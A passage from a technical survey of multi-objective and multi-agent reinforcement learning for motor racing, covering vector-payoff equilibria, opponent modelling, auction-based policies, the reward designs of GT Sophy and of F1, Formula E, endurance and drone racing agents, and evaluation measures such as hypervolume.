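|---|---|---|
| Player 1: left | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Player 1: right | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

Player 1's utility is x² + y², which rewards extremes, while player 2's is xy, which rewards balance. If they choose left with probabilities p and q, the average return is (2(p + q), 4 − 2(p + q)). Player 2 can always restore the balanced return (2, 2) by setting q to 1 − p, and player 1 can always upset it again. For example, if both flip a coin, player 1's utility is 8, but player 1 can raise it to 10 by always choosing left, which gives (3, 1). Player 2 then switches to always choosing right, player 1 switches to right too, and the cycle continues.

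Under ESR, the two coin flips are an equilibrium of the same game, because neither player can change its own average by choosing differently. Player 1 averages 12 and player 2 averages 2.

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) shows that an equilibrium exists under SER if every player's utility is continuous and quasiconcave, meaning that a mixture of two return vectors is never worse than the worse of the two. Player 2's utility meets this condition, but player 1's does not. The paper also shows that there may be no equilibrium if every player's utility is strictly convex, like player 1's. Such players gain nothing by randomising, so an equilibrium usually has to consist of fixed actions, and some games have no such equilibrium.

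Even when a game has equilibria under both criteria, the number of equilibria can differ and the two sets may have none in common. However, an SER equilibrium in which no player randomises is always an ESR equilibrium too.

Players can also use different criteria in the same game. In an example from Röpke and colleagues, an occasional gym visitor cares about each workout, while an athlete cares about the average of many. The visitor always runs. The athlete's utility is cardio times strength, so running, which gives (4, 1), and lifting, which gives (1, 4), each have a utility of 4. Alternating equally gives an average of (2.5, 2.5) and a utility of 6.25, so under SER the athlete mixes the two. A race between a team that needs a win today and a team managing a whole season has the same structure.

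A shared signal that recommends an action to each player can create stability, depending on how equilibrium is defined. In the left–right game, Rădulescu and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the signal recommends all four combinations of actions equally often and each player evaluates its average return separately for each recommendation. Player 2 then has a utility of 3. It could get 4 by flipping a coin to choose its action, but their definition of equilibrium only rules out gains from switching to another fixed action.

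If agents keep cycling in self-play, where they train against copies of themselves, the cause may therefore be their utilities rather than a fault in the algorithm. In his thesis, Röpke also reduces multi-objective games to single-objective games, which lets researchers transfer algorithms between the two.

### Modelling opponents from the agent's own observations

Most methods for modelling opponents need data on the opponents' actions, at least during training. *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement. Its algorithm, DOMAC, has one network per opponent, which uses the agent's own observation to predict the probability of each action the opponent might take. The policy then averages its response over the predicted combinations of actions.

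Suppose the car expects rival A to defend with probability 0.6 and rival B with probability 0.5, independently of each other.

| Predicted behaviour | Probability | Chance that the car attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Both defend | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Only A defends | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Only B defends | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Neither defends | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The car attacks with probability 0.03 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.46. The number of action combinations grows quickly as opponents are added. Three opponents with six actions each have 216 combinations, so DOMAC typically samples 80 of them.

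The opponent networks learn only from the agent's return. If a prediction leads to a better action, training makes that prediction more likely. A quantile critic with five particles evaluates the actions, and the mean of its particles trains both the policy and the opponent networks.

Sun and colleagues tested DOMAC on eight tasks from a predator–prey game, the bomb-laying game Pommerman and the strategy game StarCraft II. The table gives the share of the training run that each method needed to match the best result of MAAC, a standard multi-agent method that does not model opponents.

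| Method | Five predators, two prey | Pommerman, all against all | StarCraft, five units against six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAAC | 77.1% | 76.4% | 72.0% |
| MAAC with opponent models | 45.2% | 52.4% | 66.3% |
| MAAC with a quantile critic | 42.4% | 48.1% | 56.3% |
| MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO | 39.5% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| DOMAC, with both additions | 30.2% | 39.1% | 29.3% |
| Agent given the opponents' true policies | 16.9% | 35.8% | 27.6% |

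Each addition helps by itself, and the two together help more. In the predator–prey game, the quantile critic also brought the predictions closer to the opponents' real behaviour. Hiding the opponents from the agent's observations lowered performance, so the networks seem to use what the agent can see of its opponents.

DOMAC's policy learns from the mean, so the results do not show that DOMAC handles risk better. Five particles are also too few to represent a rare crash. Increasing the number of particles from 3 to 15 raised the predator–prey return from 857 to 975, but it also raised evaluation time from 6 seconds to 44. The opponents had fixed policies throughout, and the researchers leave adaptive opponents to future work.

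### Level-k reasoning

Gallego and colleagues model opponents that learn. They assume the agent sees each opponent's action and reward after every step. The critic estimates an average return Q(s,a,b) for each pair of the agent's action a and an opponent's action b, and the agent weights these values by the probability it forecasts for each b.

The forecast depends on how strategic the agent assumes the opponent to be. A level-1 agent assumes a level-0 opponent, which ignores the agent, so it predicts the opponent's next action by counting past ones. If the opponent has defended in 6 of 8 attacks and the agent starts with one imaginary observation of each of the two actions, the forecast probability of defending is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7. The agent can also give old observations less weight so that the forecast adapts when the opponent changes. A level-2 agent assumes that the opponent forecasts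 the agent's actions in this way. It estimates the opponent's Q-values and predicts the action with the highest estimate. Each extra level adds another set of Q-values, so memory and computation grow in proportion to the level.

In one test, an opponent hid a reward of 50 in whichever of two boxes the agent had recently chosen less often, and a penalty of 50 in the other. An ordinary Q-learner scored about −20 and a level-1 agent about 0. A level-2 agent learned to exploit the opponent and scored about 40.

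The test with two attackers is a resource-allocation game. The agent places two units of defence across three positions. It gains 1 at an attacked position if it has more resources there than the attackers, and loses 1 if it has fewer. Each attacker estimates how often the agent defends each position and attacks the one with the lowest estimate. A level-1 agent lost less to the attackers than an ordinary Q-learner.

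This is limited evidence about handling several opponents. Both attackers follow the same rule, so they always attack the same position and act as a single opponent. To keep the forecasts manageable, Gallego and colleagues suggest predicting independent opponents separately and multiplying the probabilities. If each attacker chose each position a third of the time, this method would predict that they attack the same position in only a third of rounds, although they always do. Two rivals that react to the same gap on the track could cause the same error.

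An agent can also do worse if it assumes its opponent is more sophisticated than it is. A level-3 agent exploited a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent. It was more reliable to keep several opponent models and give more weight to those that had predicted well. In a repeated game of Chicken, a level-2 agent faced LOQA, a method designed to steer its opponent's learning. Neither yielded, and both got the worst result, −4 per round. An agent with several models predicted that LOQA would not yield, so it yielded and got −2. Two cars heading for one corner could also both fail to yield, so the designer should also test the car against rivals it did not meet in training.

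Both DOMAC and the level-k agents use a single reward. Extending them to a joint distribution of time, energy and places would take much more memory if the critic stored a separate distribution for every combination of rival actions. With 2,000 particles and 25 combinations, the critic would store 150,000 numbers for each of the car's own actions instead of 6,000. A network that takes the rivals' actions as an input could avoid this storage, but it would still have to learn all the combinations.

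### Tasks that appear and expire

A rival may come within range for a few laps and then drop back, so the number of active objectives can change during a run. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) studies objectives from one family, such as reaching different moving targets. Its main example is a robot that feeds cats in a shelter. Each cat wanders and disappears after a fixed time, and the robot receives a reward for feeding it or an equal penalty for missing it.

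The system runs a copy of the same trained policy for each cat. Each copy proposes an action and a bid, and the copy with the highest bid controls the robot for a set number of steps, until the next auction. The system adds a copy when a cat appears and removes it when the cat leaves. A learned summary of all active cats lets each copy take the other cats into account, however many there are.

Without a penalty for bidding, every policy would learn to bid too high, so training penalizes either the winner only (Winner-Pays) or every bidder (All-Pay) by ρ times its bid. The most a policy should bid depends on its control gain, the difference between its expected return if it wins the auction and if it loses. Suppose one cat is about to disappear, and its policy has an expected return of +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses, a gain of 2. Another cat will stay longer, and its policy has a gain of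 only 0.5. With ρ = 0.1, winning justifies a bid of up to 20 for the first policy and up to 5 for the second.

Under Winner-Pays, Shabadi and Mallik prove that the policy with the largest gain wins in every equilibrium without random bids if its lead exceeds ρ and the maximum bid is high enough. Under All-Pay with at least three policies and a clear order among the largest gains, the equilibrium requires random bids. The policy with the largest gain, G₁, then wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁), where G₂ is the second-largest gain. This probability is 0.875 in the example if all other gains are below 0.5.

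They compared the auctions with a single policy trained by PPO on all the objectives and with Deep W-learning (DWN), an earlier method that also chooses among separate policies by urgency. The table gives average scores over ten seeds. In the two Atari games, each enemy ship is a separate objective.

| Method | Cat feeding | Assault | Air Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay auction | 72.5 | 577 | 3,870 |
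| Winner-Pays auction | 49.4 | 556 | 3,903 |
| Single PPO policy | 51.8 | 359 | 3,549 |
| DWN | −10.3 | 311 | 2,438 |

The PPO score for cat feeding comes from the best of four reward designs, the one that gave urgent cats more weight. The other three had negative scores. Much of the auction's apparent advantage over a single policy therefore depends on how well the designer sets that policy's reward, although All-Pay still did better than the best version. In Assault, most bids were zero, so the system chose the winner almost at random. The gain there probably comes from splitting the problem into separate objectives rather than from judging their urgency.

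A system trained with eight cats also worked with up to 14 without retraining and still served every target. In another version, the robot had a battery and could visit three moving charging stations. The cats had priorities from 1 to 4, and a separate policy bid for charging. The All-Pay system fed cats with a total priority of 195 per run and ran out of charge 0.07 times on average, compared with 112 and 3.81 for a single PPO policy. This comparison favours the auction because the designers raised the charging policy's bids according to the battery level, while PPO received an unweighted sum of the rewards.

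The auction can make poor choices when several less urgent tasks together matter more than the most urgent one. If one cat is about to disappear in a corner and several others are waiting in the opposite corner, the robot may go to the single cat and miss the group. A race car could spend its charge on one closing gap when saving the charge would let it pass both rivals later. The method also aims to maximise the sum of rewards, so it does not suit a team that counts places only if the car stays within its energy budget.

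## How racing agents balance pace, energy and rivals

Existing racing agents use few of the methods from the previous sections. Most add up their objectives with fixed, hand-tuned weights, and their designers focus on choosing the terms of the sum and the opponents to train against. Some agents drive the car and act many times a second. Others act as the race strategist and decide once a lap how much energy the driver may use.

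### GT Sophy's reward

Sony AI developed GT Sophy to race against the best human players of Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation 4 game. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, explain how they trained it. The agent controls the steering, throttle and brake ten times a second. Its reward is a weighted sum of these terms:

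- progress, in metres along the centre line since the last step, which counts only while the car is on the track
- passing, in metres gained on each rival that is at most 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind, with an equal loss when the rival gains ground
- a fixed penalty for any contact with another car, and a further one for hitting a car from behind, which grows with the square of the speed difference
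- penalties for leaving the track, touching a wall and, on two of the three tracks, sliding the tyres

The sum contains no term for fuel.

When the reward included only the progress term, the agent learned to follow any rival that was fast enough, because following earned almost as much as passing without the risk of a crash. Suppose that following a rival for ten seconds earns 600 points. A successful pass takes the car 20 metres further and earns 620, but one attempt in twenty ends in a crash and earns nothing. An attempt therefore earns 0.95 × 620 = 589 points on average, so the agent stays behind. If each metre gained on the rival earns another 3 points, a successful pass earns 680 and an attempt averages 646, so the agent tries to pass.

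The passing term is symmetric so that the agent cannot collect points by repeatedly dropping back and passing again. It also gives the agent a reason to defend. In four-car team races, where the two teams share 39 points, a team trained without the passing term averaged 14.9 points, compared with 19.7 for the full design.

Collisions were harder to score because human stewards decide who caused them, and the stewards' rules are ambiguous. Wurman and colleagues tried to build blame into the penalty, but the more precisely they modelled it, the more aggressive the agents seemed to stewards and test drivers. They eventually penalised every collision, whoever was at fault, and added extra penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably punish. On the fastest track, the Circuit de la Sarthe, raising the general penalty made the agent timid. An additional penalty for unsporting collisions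 worked better because it didn't discourage ordinary close racing.

### What the quantile critic added

GT Sophy learns with QR-SAC, which adds quantile critics to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions that also rewards the policy for acting unpredictably. QR-SAC has two critics with 32 quantiles each. To form a target, it adds the rewards of the next seven steps to the discounted quantiles predicted for the state after them. It takes those quantiles from the critic with the lower average, which guards against overestimates. The policy learns from the lower of the two average returns and does not use the rest of the distribution.

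When Wurman and colleagues replaced the quantile critic with an ordinary one, laps of the Lago Maggiore circuit took more than half a second longer on average over five training runs. That difference would have made the agent slower than the best human on that track. This was a solo time trial, so the benefit cannot have come from predicting rivals. As with C51 on Atari, the distribution seems to have made learning more accurate without changing how the agent treats risk.

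### Why GT Sophy did not train only against itself

An agent that races only against copies of itself learns to expect perfect driving. Human drivers sometimes brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and an agent that does not anticipate this hits them from behind and receives the penalty. A driver's mistake in racing can hurt both that driver and an opponent, whereas a mistake in Go or chess can only help the other player.

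Wurman and colleagues therefore trained against a mixture of agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. To measure the effect, they ran sets of ten races on the Sarthe track against copies of the finished agent, recording the team score and the number of "questionable collisions", meaning contact that might earn a penalty. Agents trained only against the built-in drivers were too aggressive, while those trained against an aggressive opponent were less competitive. Removing parts of the collision penalty also made the agent much more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards rejected all of these variants as unsportsmanlike.

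The agent can practice some skills only when an opponent is in the right position. A slipstream pass requires a rival just ahead on a long straight, so that the following car meets less air resistance, and this may not happen at all in a race. If the rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. The researchers picked a few such situations for each track with help from a retired competitive player, and started many training runs from variations of them. In these runs, simple controllers steered the rivals along chosen lines. Other runs had zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby. Each training batch contained a fixed share of data from each situation, because the agent otherwise forgot skills from one round to the next.

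Four copies of GT Sophy lost to four leading Japanese players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and beat them by 104 to 52 in October. Between the races, the researchers enlarged the network, adjusted the rewards and features, and improved the training situations and opponents, so one cannot tell from the results which change mattered most.

The reward weights only partly determined the trade-off between speed and clean driving. Performance kept shifting during training, so the researchers saved thousands of policies and kept those on the Pareto front of lap time, collisions and track-limit violations. A committee then chose among them after further races and reports from test drivers. On Sarthe they used two policies in one race, a careful one for the crowded first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that.

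The finished agent was weak at strategy. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when the rival had enough room left to pass it back. It also fought to overtake cars that were about to slow down for a penalty, instead of waiting.

### Later Gran Turismo agents

The basic method has changed little. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained an agent that drives using a small camera image and the car's own motion sensors. The agent again uses QR-SAC with 32 quantiles. Only the critic receives the exact positions of the track and the rivals, and only during training.

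The paper gives all the weights, so we can calculate when a pass is worth a collision. Progress has a weight of 1 and passing a weight of 3. The penalty for a collision is 6 plus half the square of the speed difference. If distances are in metres and speeds in metres per second, moving from 10 metres behind a rival to 10 metres ahead earns a passing reward of 60. A brief touch at a speed difference of 4 brings a penalty of 6 + 8 = 14, so the pass is still worth making. At a difference of 12, the penalty is 6 + 72 = 78, which exceeds the passing reward. The squared term is a utility that the designer applies to each impact separately, before adding up the rewards over the race.

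Lee and colleagues trained the agent in races with between 0 and 19 of the game's built-in drivers and varied the rivals' engine power and weight by up to 25 per cent. In tests, it started last of 20 cars and consistently finished first. On the Tokyo track, it won by larger margins than a human champion who faced the same built-in drivers. The agent and the champion did not race each other. Experience with GT Sophy suggests that an agent trained this way might be too aggressive against people.

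Designers still combine reward terms in a weighted sum, as *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports for its Gran Turismo 7 agents. Some have begun to automate the choice of terms. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes the reward code, QR-SAC trains agents with it, and a second model that can interpret images picks the preferred agent.

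At the Gran Turismo World Series finals in Amsterdam, Sony AI demonstrated an experimental GT Sophy that also took fuel into account. In an interview for GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy Learns Tire Management and Fuel Consumption*, Sony researcher Patrick MacAlpine said the team had given the agent information about its fuel and tyre wear and penalised it for burning fuel and wearing its tyres. Human players acted as race engineers and could switch the car between five pace settings during the race, each corresponding to a different amount of tyre wear that the agent tried to save. This resembles a preference-conditioned policy.

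GT Sophy sometimes made its fuel and tyres last longer than the researchers had expected. However, people chose its pace, and MacAlpine said the team was still working out how to include race strategy. Sony AI (2025) announced in March that players could set GT Sophy 2.1's tyre and fuel consumption. Version 3.0 followed in December, in a game mode that includes 24-hour races, according to Gran Turismo. Fuel matters in a race that long, but an agent can finish one without having learned to plan its fuel use.

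### Fuel, battery and tyres in Formula 1

A Formula 1 car has both a combustion engine and an electric motor, so its team has to ration fuel and battery charge. In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose, before each lap, how much fuel and battery energy to use and whether to stop for soft, medium or hard tyres. A simulator then calculates the lap time, which is shorter when the car uses more energy or has fresh soft tyres, and longer when its tyres are worn or its fuel load is heavy. On the simulated Bahrain circuit, a car that starts the lap between 0.2 and 1.35 seconds behind its rival also loses time, because air disturbed by the rival reduces its grip in corners.

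The agent observes its own fuel and charge, but only what a real team could see of the rival, such as tyre age, pit stops and the time gap.

After every lap, Fieni and colleagues subtract the agent's time gap to its rival from its reward, so a lead earns points. They also add a bonus for finishing first, roughly equal to all the lap rewards combined. They decided against rewarding only the win because that reward came too late for the agent to learn from, made training unstable and encouraged the agents to concentrate on hindering each other.

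The size of the bonus matters because adding up the gaps favours an early lead. In a four-lap race, for example, one strategy might trail by 2 seconds for three laps and then finish 3 seconds ahead, for a total of −2 − 2 − 2 + 3 = −3. Another might lead by 1 second for three laps and finish 1 second behind, for a total of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = +2. The winning strategy scores higher only if the bonus is more than 5.

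The agent in this design spends limited fuel and charge to gain time. It gets no separate reward for energy, so a team that wanted some left at the finish would have to add an objective for it.

The policy has two parts. The researchers first took a policy trained to minimise race time for a car on its own and froze its network. They then trained a second network, which also receives the information about the rival, to correct the first one's decisions:

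action = single-car action + correction

The agent starts from a sensible race plan and adapts only a correction to the opponent, so training cannot erase the plan. The algorithm is standard soft actor-critic (SAC), with a critic that predicts average returns.

At first the only opponent is the single-car policy. The researchers rate the agents by Elo, the chess system in which a win against a strong player counts for more than a win against a weak one. The program saves a copy of the learning agent whenever its rating exceeds the best existing agent's by 10 points. For each new race, the program draws an opponent at random from the top-ranked copies, which keeps the agent from adapting to just one rival. Training took about three hours on one workstation.

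| Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1970 | 946 | 914 | 970 |

Agent A beat each of the other three. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 1,000 points means an expected score of 99.7 per cent. But all four agents come from the same training process, so the ratings show only that A is much stronger than the other three, not how it compares with human strategists.

In a race against B, agent A started half a second behind. It dropped back to about 1.6 seconds behind B, just outside the disturbed air, and saved fuel. A stopped for soft tyres on lap 19 and took the lead when B stopped three laps later. This manoeuvre is known as an undercut, and nobody had programmed it. A stopped again on lap 33, caught up over the next 17 laps and won by 12.82 seconds after about 90 minutes of racing. All four agents with a correction network were faster from behind than the single-car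 policy in the same position.

The simulation has only one rival and no chance events such as safety cars or rain. Any spread in the results comes from the starting gap and the agents' own choices, so a distributional critic would have had little to learn.

### Saving energy behind a rival in endurance racing

In electric endurance racing, a car can save energy by following a rival, where air resistance is lower, and so need less time to recharge later. De Vries, van den Eshof and colleagues (2026), in *Competitor-aware Race Management for Electric Endurance Racing*, studied this in a simulated 45-lap race between two identical cars at Zandvoort.

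One method splits the problem into two levels. The lower level looks for a Nash equilibrium of a single lap by calculating how both drivers would steer, accelerate and brake, given the energy they may use. Solving this each time would be too slow for training, so a neural network learns to imitate the solutions. At the upper level, a learning agent decides before each lap how much energy to spend, when to stop and how much to charge. As in the Formula 1 system, the agent learns corrections to a charging-stop plan made for a single car.

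The leading car picks an amount of energy between 3 and 9 per cent of the battery, and the following car picks the change in the time gap that it wants by the end of the lap. If both picked an amount of energy, the follower could overtake by accident when the leader saved more than expected. Real drivers would avoid this because they can see each other.

The agent receives its main reward at the finish, for being ahead and for the size of its lead. To give it earlier feedback, de Vries and colleagues predict the final gap after every lap and turn the prediction x into a potential

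Φ = w · sign(x) · log(1 + |x|)

where w is a weight. The reward for a lap is γ times the new potential minus the old one. With w and γ set to 1, an improvement from half a second behind to 6 seconds ahead earns 2.35 points, and a further improvement to 19 seconds ahead earns only 1.05. The logarithm keeps a large lead from dominating the reward.

Rewards of this form telescope like the one for stock-based training, so in theory they do not change which policy is best, provided the potential at the end of the race is zero or the same for every policy. The formula printed in the paper leaves the last potential in the total, and that potential depends on the predicted lead. The agent therefore gets slightly more credit for a large winning margin than the final reward alone would give.

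The agent trains with PPO against a pool of earlier policies. A new policy joins the pool once it consistently beats every member, and the agent races more often against the policies that beat it most. Policies in the pool stop learning, because de Vries and colleagues expected training against a constantly changing opponent to fail. They also let the policy randomise, since an opponent can always counter a predictable strategy, as in rock–paper–scissors.

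The car that started second followed the leader at about half a second and saved energy until the charging stops. It needed less charging and came out 6 seconds ahead with 4 percentage points more battery. It won by 19.4 seconds. The leader tried to limit the damage by driving hard early on, which reduces the benefit of following, and by stopping as soon as it could finish the race on a charge of 78.1 per cent. (Charging slows down considerably above 80 per cent.)

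Over 1,000 test races, the car that started second always won. With a single-car strategy, both cars would follow the same plan and finish in the order they started. The result shows that reacting to the rival can decide a race in this simulator, but it may be weaker evidence than 1,000 independent races would provide, because the researchers used each policy's most likely action and the paper does not mention any variation between the starts. The leader may also have no good defence in this model, because the lower level gives it no reason to block an overtake that it cannot prevent.

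Following closely slowed the Formula 1 agent but helped the endurance agent win. A reward for leading after every lap would penalise the endurance strategy for most of the race. For the example car, the designer should therefore check in the simulator whether following uses extra energy or saves it before rewarding early gains in position.

### Individual and team strategies in Formula E

Formula E races involve several opponents, and some cars belong to the same team. In *Formula-E multi-car race strategy development*, Liu, Fotouhi and Auger (2024) simulated 12-lap races in which each car has 20 kWh of energy and must keep its battery below 58 °C. Each car must also use attack mode, a short period of extra power that it activates by leaving the normal racing line.

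Before each lap, the agent chooses one of four tactics: chase, overtake, maintain the gap, or ignore the others. It then picks which rival to apply the tactic to, an amount of energy between 1.2 and 2.2 kWh, and how carefully to manage the battery temperature. Keeping a steady gap close behind another car saves energy. Overtaking can use extra energy, except when the other car is a teammate.

Most of the reward comes at the end of the race and depends on finishing position. Liu and colleagues smooth the jumps between positions because sudden changes in reward are hard for a network to learn. If first place is worth 10 points and second place 8, a car that finishes just behind the winner gets between 8 and 10 points. Smaller penalties discourage impossible actions, such as overtaking a car far ahead. A flat or overheated battery ends the car's race and brings a penalty, which is larger if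 many laps remain. Unused charge earns no reward, so energy acts only as a limit.

The agent usually cannot see a rival's charge. The simulator occasionally provides it, along with the age of the information, as television coverage or team radio might. The policy has a memory so that it can infer a rival's plan from several laps of behaviour. It learns with PPO and an ordinary critic. Opponents come from a pool of earlier policies, and those that finish well and rarely drop out appear more often. Weaker ones stay in the pool so that the agent does not forget how to beat them.

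Liu and colleagues trained one series of policies to maximise each car's result and another to maximise a pair's result. Four days of computing produced 29 individual and 28 team policies. The individual policies learned to overtake early, while the battery was still cool, and to manage its temperature towards the end. The team policies also used early overtaking but soon replaced it with maintaining and chasing.

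When the researchers put individual and team policies in the same races, the latest individual policy finished close to first on average, but the team policies collected more points per team. Giving the individual policy an equally strong partner raised its team's score, though not to the level of the team policies. Its own average position got worse because the two cars fought each other. A reward for gaining places therefore has to account for teammates. In the example race, the designer would need to know whether one of the two rivals is a teammate before giving +1 for passing either of them.

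### Racing several drones

Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested their agents on real hardware. Up to four small drones fly through seven gates on a 75-metre course at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. At each of 50 steps a second, the reward is

progress − rotation penalty − proximity penalty + rank reward

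Progress is the distance gained towards the next gate. At a typical speed of 15 metres per second, progress adds 0.3 to the reward at each step. With four drones, the leader also gets a rank reward of 0.01 per step and the last drone gets 0.0025. The difference between them is only 2.5 per cent of the progress reward, so the agents mainly learn to fly fast, with a slight preference for being ahead.

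The proximity penalty begins when another drone is within 20 centimetres and rises steeply as the gap closes. At 15 metres per second, a drone loses about 0.03 in reward per step if its rival is 15 centimetres away. At 11 centimetres it loses about 0.57, which is more than it gains from progress. A collision brings a further penalty and usually ends the run. Increasing one coefficient of the proximity term makes the drones slower and safer. With the chosen value, drones in races of four completed over 89 per cent of the course on average.

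The agent is trained using PPO with a critic that predicts average returns. In three quarters of the training rounds, its opponents are earlier versions of itself, with recent versions chosen more often. In the rest, they come from a fixed league of 20 policies. Four of these were trained alone and ignore other drones, and sixteen come from groups of agents that learned together. An attention network condenses the observations of all opponents into a fixed-size summary, so the same policy can race against any number of them.

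Geles and colleagues compared the training methods in 64,000 simulated races between four drones.

| Training | Average lap (s) | Behaviour in races |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without seeing rivals | 4.93 | fails to finish most races |
| Four agents learning together | 5.02 | collides with unfamiliar opponents |
| Earlier versions of itself | 5.06 | completes about 80 per cent |
| Earlier versions and the league | 4.96 | highest completion of all |

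The agents that had trained together each settled on their own line through the course, so they avoided each other almost perfectly. When one of them raced against copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60 per cent, because it had learned to cooperate with its three training partners but had learned little about opponents in general.

In races against copies of themselves, averaged over different numbers of drones, league-trained agents crashed in 23 per cent of cases and solo-trained agents in 78 per cent. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, the league-trained agents' completion rate was only 56 per cent.

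Solo-trained agents won the largest share of the mixed races but also crashed most often. They may be the better choice if only first place counts, while any scoring that rewards regular finishes favours the league agents. A critic's estimate of the average reward per race would not show this difference, so the team would need to compare the probabilities of winning and crashing.

On the real course, the league-trained policy raced against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. It completed the course in all five one-on-one races, while Schaepper completed 53 per cent of it on average. In four races with three autonomous drones, the drones averaged 92 per cent and Schaepper 58 per cent. Schaepper had finished every solo trial, but he tended to take more risks when he was behind. There were only nine races, and the autonomous drones received exact positions from a motion-capture system.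 The reward used to train them has no energy term.

### Which agents combine all three features

| Agent | Decisions | Distributional critic | Manages energy | Rivals in a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy, 2022 | 10 a second | yes, 32 quantiles | no | up to 7 |
| Camera-based Gran Turismo agent | 10 a second | yes, 32 quantiles | no | up to 19 |
| Experimental GT Sophy | not stated | not stated | saves fuel and tyres at a pace set by people | several |
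| Formula 1 strategist | 1 a lap | no | fuel and battery | 1 |
| Endurance strategist | 1 a lap | no | battery and charging | 1 |
| Formula E strategist | 1 a lap | no | battery and temperature | several |
| Racing drones | 50 a second | no | no | 3 in training, up to 7 in tests |

No published agent is known to learn a return distribution while also managing its energy and racing against several rivals. The Formula E strategist does the last two but doesn't learn a distribution. The experimental GT Sophy may do all three if it kept the quantile critic, which is plausible because the Gran Turismo research agents of 2025 still used one. Even then, the critic would predict one combined return rather than separate returns for time, fuel and position, and people would still decide how hard the agent should push.

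The strategists can pursue a win without a distributional critic because their state already contains most of what a stock would record. A bonus for finishing first is an ESR objective, and an ordinary critic is enough for it if the state includes the time gap, the energy left and the stage of the race. A distribution becomes useful when the team wants to limit the worst races or change its utility after training. GT Sophy's 32 quantiles would be coarse for this, since the lowest one estimates the return at the 1.6 per cent level and could miss a battery that runs flat in one race out of 200.

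The driving agents also give little weight to distant rewards. GT Sophy's discount factor is 0.9896 per step, so a reward ten seconds away keeps 35 per cent of its weight and a reward a minute away keeps 0.2 per cent. An agent trained this way would have almost no incentive to save charge for the last lap. The Formula 1 strategist makes one decision per lap and does not discount at all, so charge saved on the first lap keeps its full value.

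For the example car, a two-level design like that of de Vries and colleagues is therefore more promising than a single agent. A strategist would set an energy budget for each lap, and a driver trained with many budgets would carry it out against the two rivals. The strategist makes only a few dozen decisions in a race of that length, so it could use a discount factor of 1 and a critic with a few thousand particles for the joint distribution of time, energy and places. None of the systems in the table tests this combination. The main difficulty would be linking the two levels, because the accuracy of the strategist's predictions depends on how well it models what the driver and the rivals will do under each budget.

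## Testing whether the agent balances its objectives

A policy can earn a high score in training and still neglect an objective, take risks that the average hides, or lose to an unfamiliar rival. For the race car, the designer can test for these problems in this order:

1. Freeze the policy and simulate races with new random seeds. Save the return vector and a lap-by-lap record of every race.
2. Report time, energy and places separately, including the worst races.
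3. Calculate combined scores.
4. Compare the critic's predictions with the observed returns.
5. Work out how many races it takes to catch a rare failure, and run that many.
6. Race against opponents that the car did not meet in training.
7. Vary the preferences and check for common failures.

### Each objective on its own

With weights of 1 per second and 3 per place, a 270-second race with one place gained and a 273-second race with two places gained both score −267, so the total score doesn't show which compromise the policy made. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) recommends reporting the return on each objective so that the team can see this. It also suggests looking at CVaR or counting catastrophic outcomes directly.

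Their advice to analyse each group of users or robots separately also applies to race conditions. Suppose the car exceeds its energy budget in 2 per cent of all races, and one race in ten is wet. It could be exceeding the budget in 1 per cent of dry races and 11 per cent of wet ones.

These figures should come from new races rather than from the critic. Hayes and colleagues warn that learned value estimates can be noisy or biased, so a team that relies on them may overlook the best policy and pick one that performs worse than expected.

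### Scores for a set of policies

Two policies have average returns of (3, 1) and (1, 3), where higher is better. With the origin as the reference point, each policy matches or beats every point in a rectangle of area 3. The rectangles overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume of the two policies is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

The choice of reference point can change the ranking. A single policy at (2.3, 2.3) has a hypervolume of 5.29 measured from the origin, which is higher than the pair's. Measured from (−1, −1), the single policy has 10.89 and the pair has 12.

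Hypervolume also favours extreme policies. Adding (10, 0.5) to the pair raises the hypervolume by 3.5, while adding the balanced policy (2, 2) raises it by only 1, although many teams would find the balanced policy more useful. In a dam-control example by Hayes and colleagues, one round of training almost doubled the expected utility but raised the hypervolume by only 30 per cent.

Expected utility is easier to interpret. It is the utility of the best result in the set for each utility function the team might have, averaged over those functions. With weights w and 1 − w on the two objectives, and all values of w equally likely, the pair scores 2.5. Adding (2, 2) does not change the score, because one of the original policies is at least as good under any weighted sum. The score depends on which utility functions the tester includes.

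*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* instead calculates the measure from the return that the network produces for the requested weights. A network that has learned both policies but always picks the wrong one scores 2.5 in the usual version and 1.5 in this one, so this version is the better test of a preference-conditioned policy.

An average over users can hide a large loss for one of them. Removing the policy at (1, 3) from the set would lower the set's expected utility only from 2.5 to 2, but a team that cares only about the second objective would get 1 instead of 3. Hayes and colleagues describe a measure for this, the maximal utility loss, which is the largest loss under any utility function when the set is compared with the best known policies.

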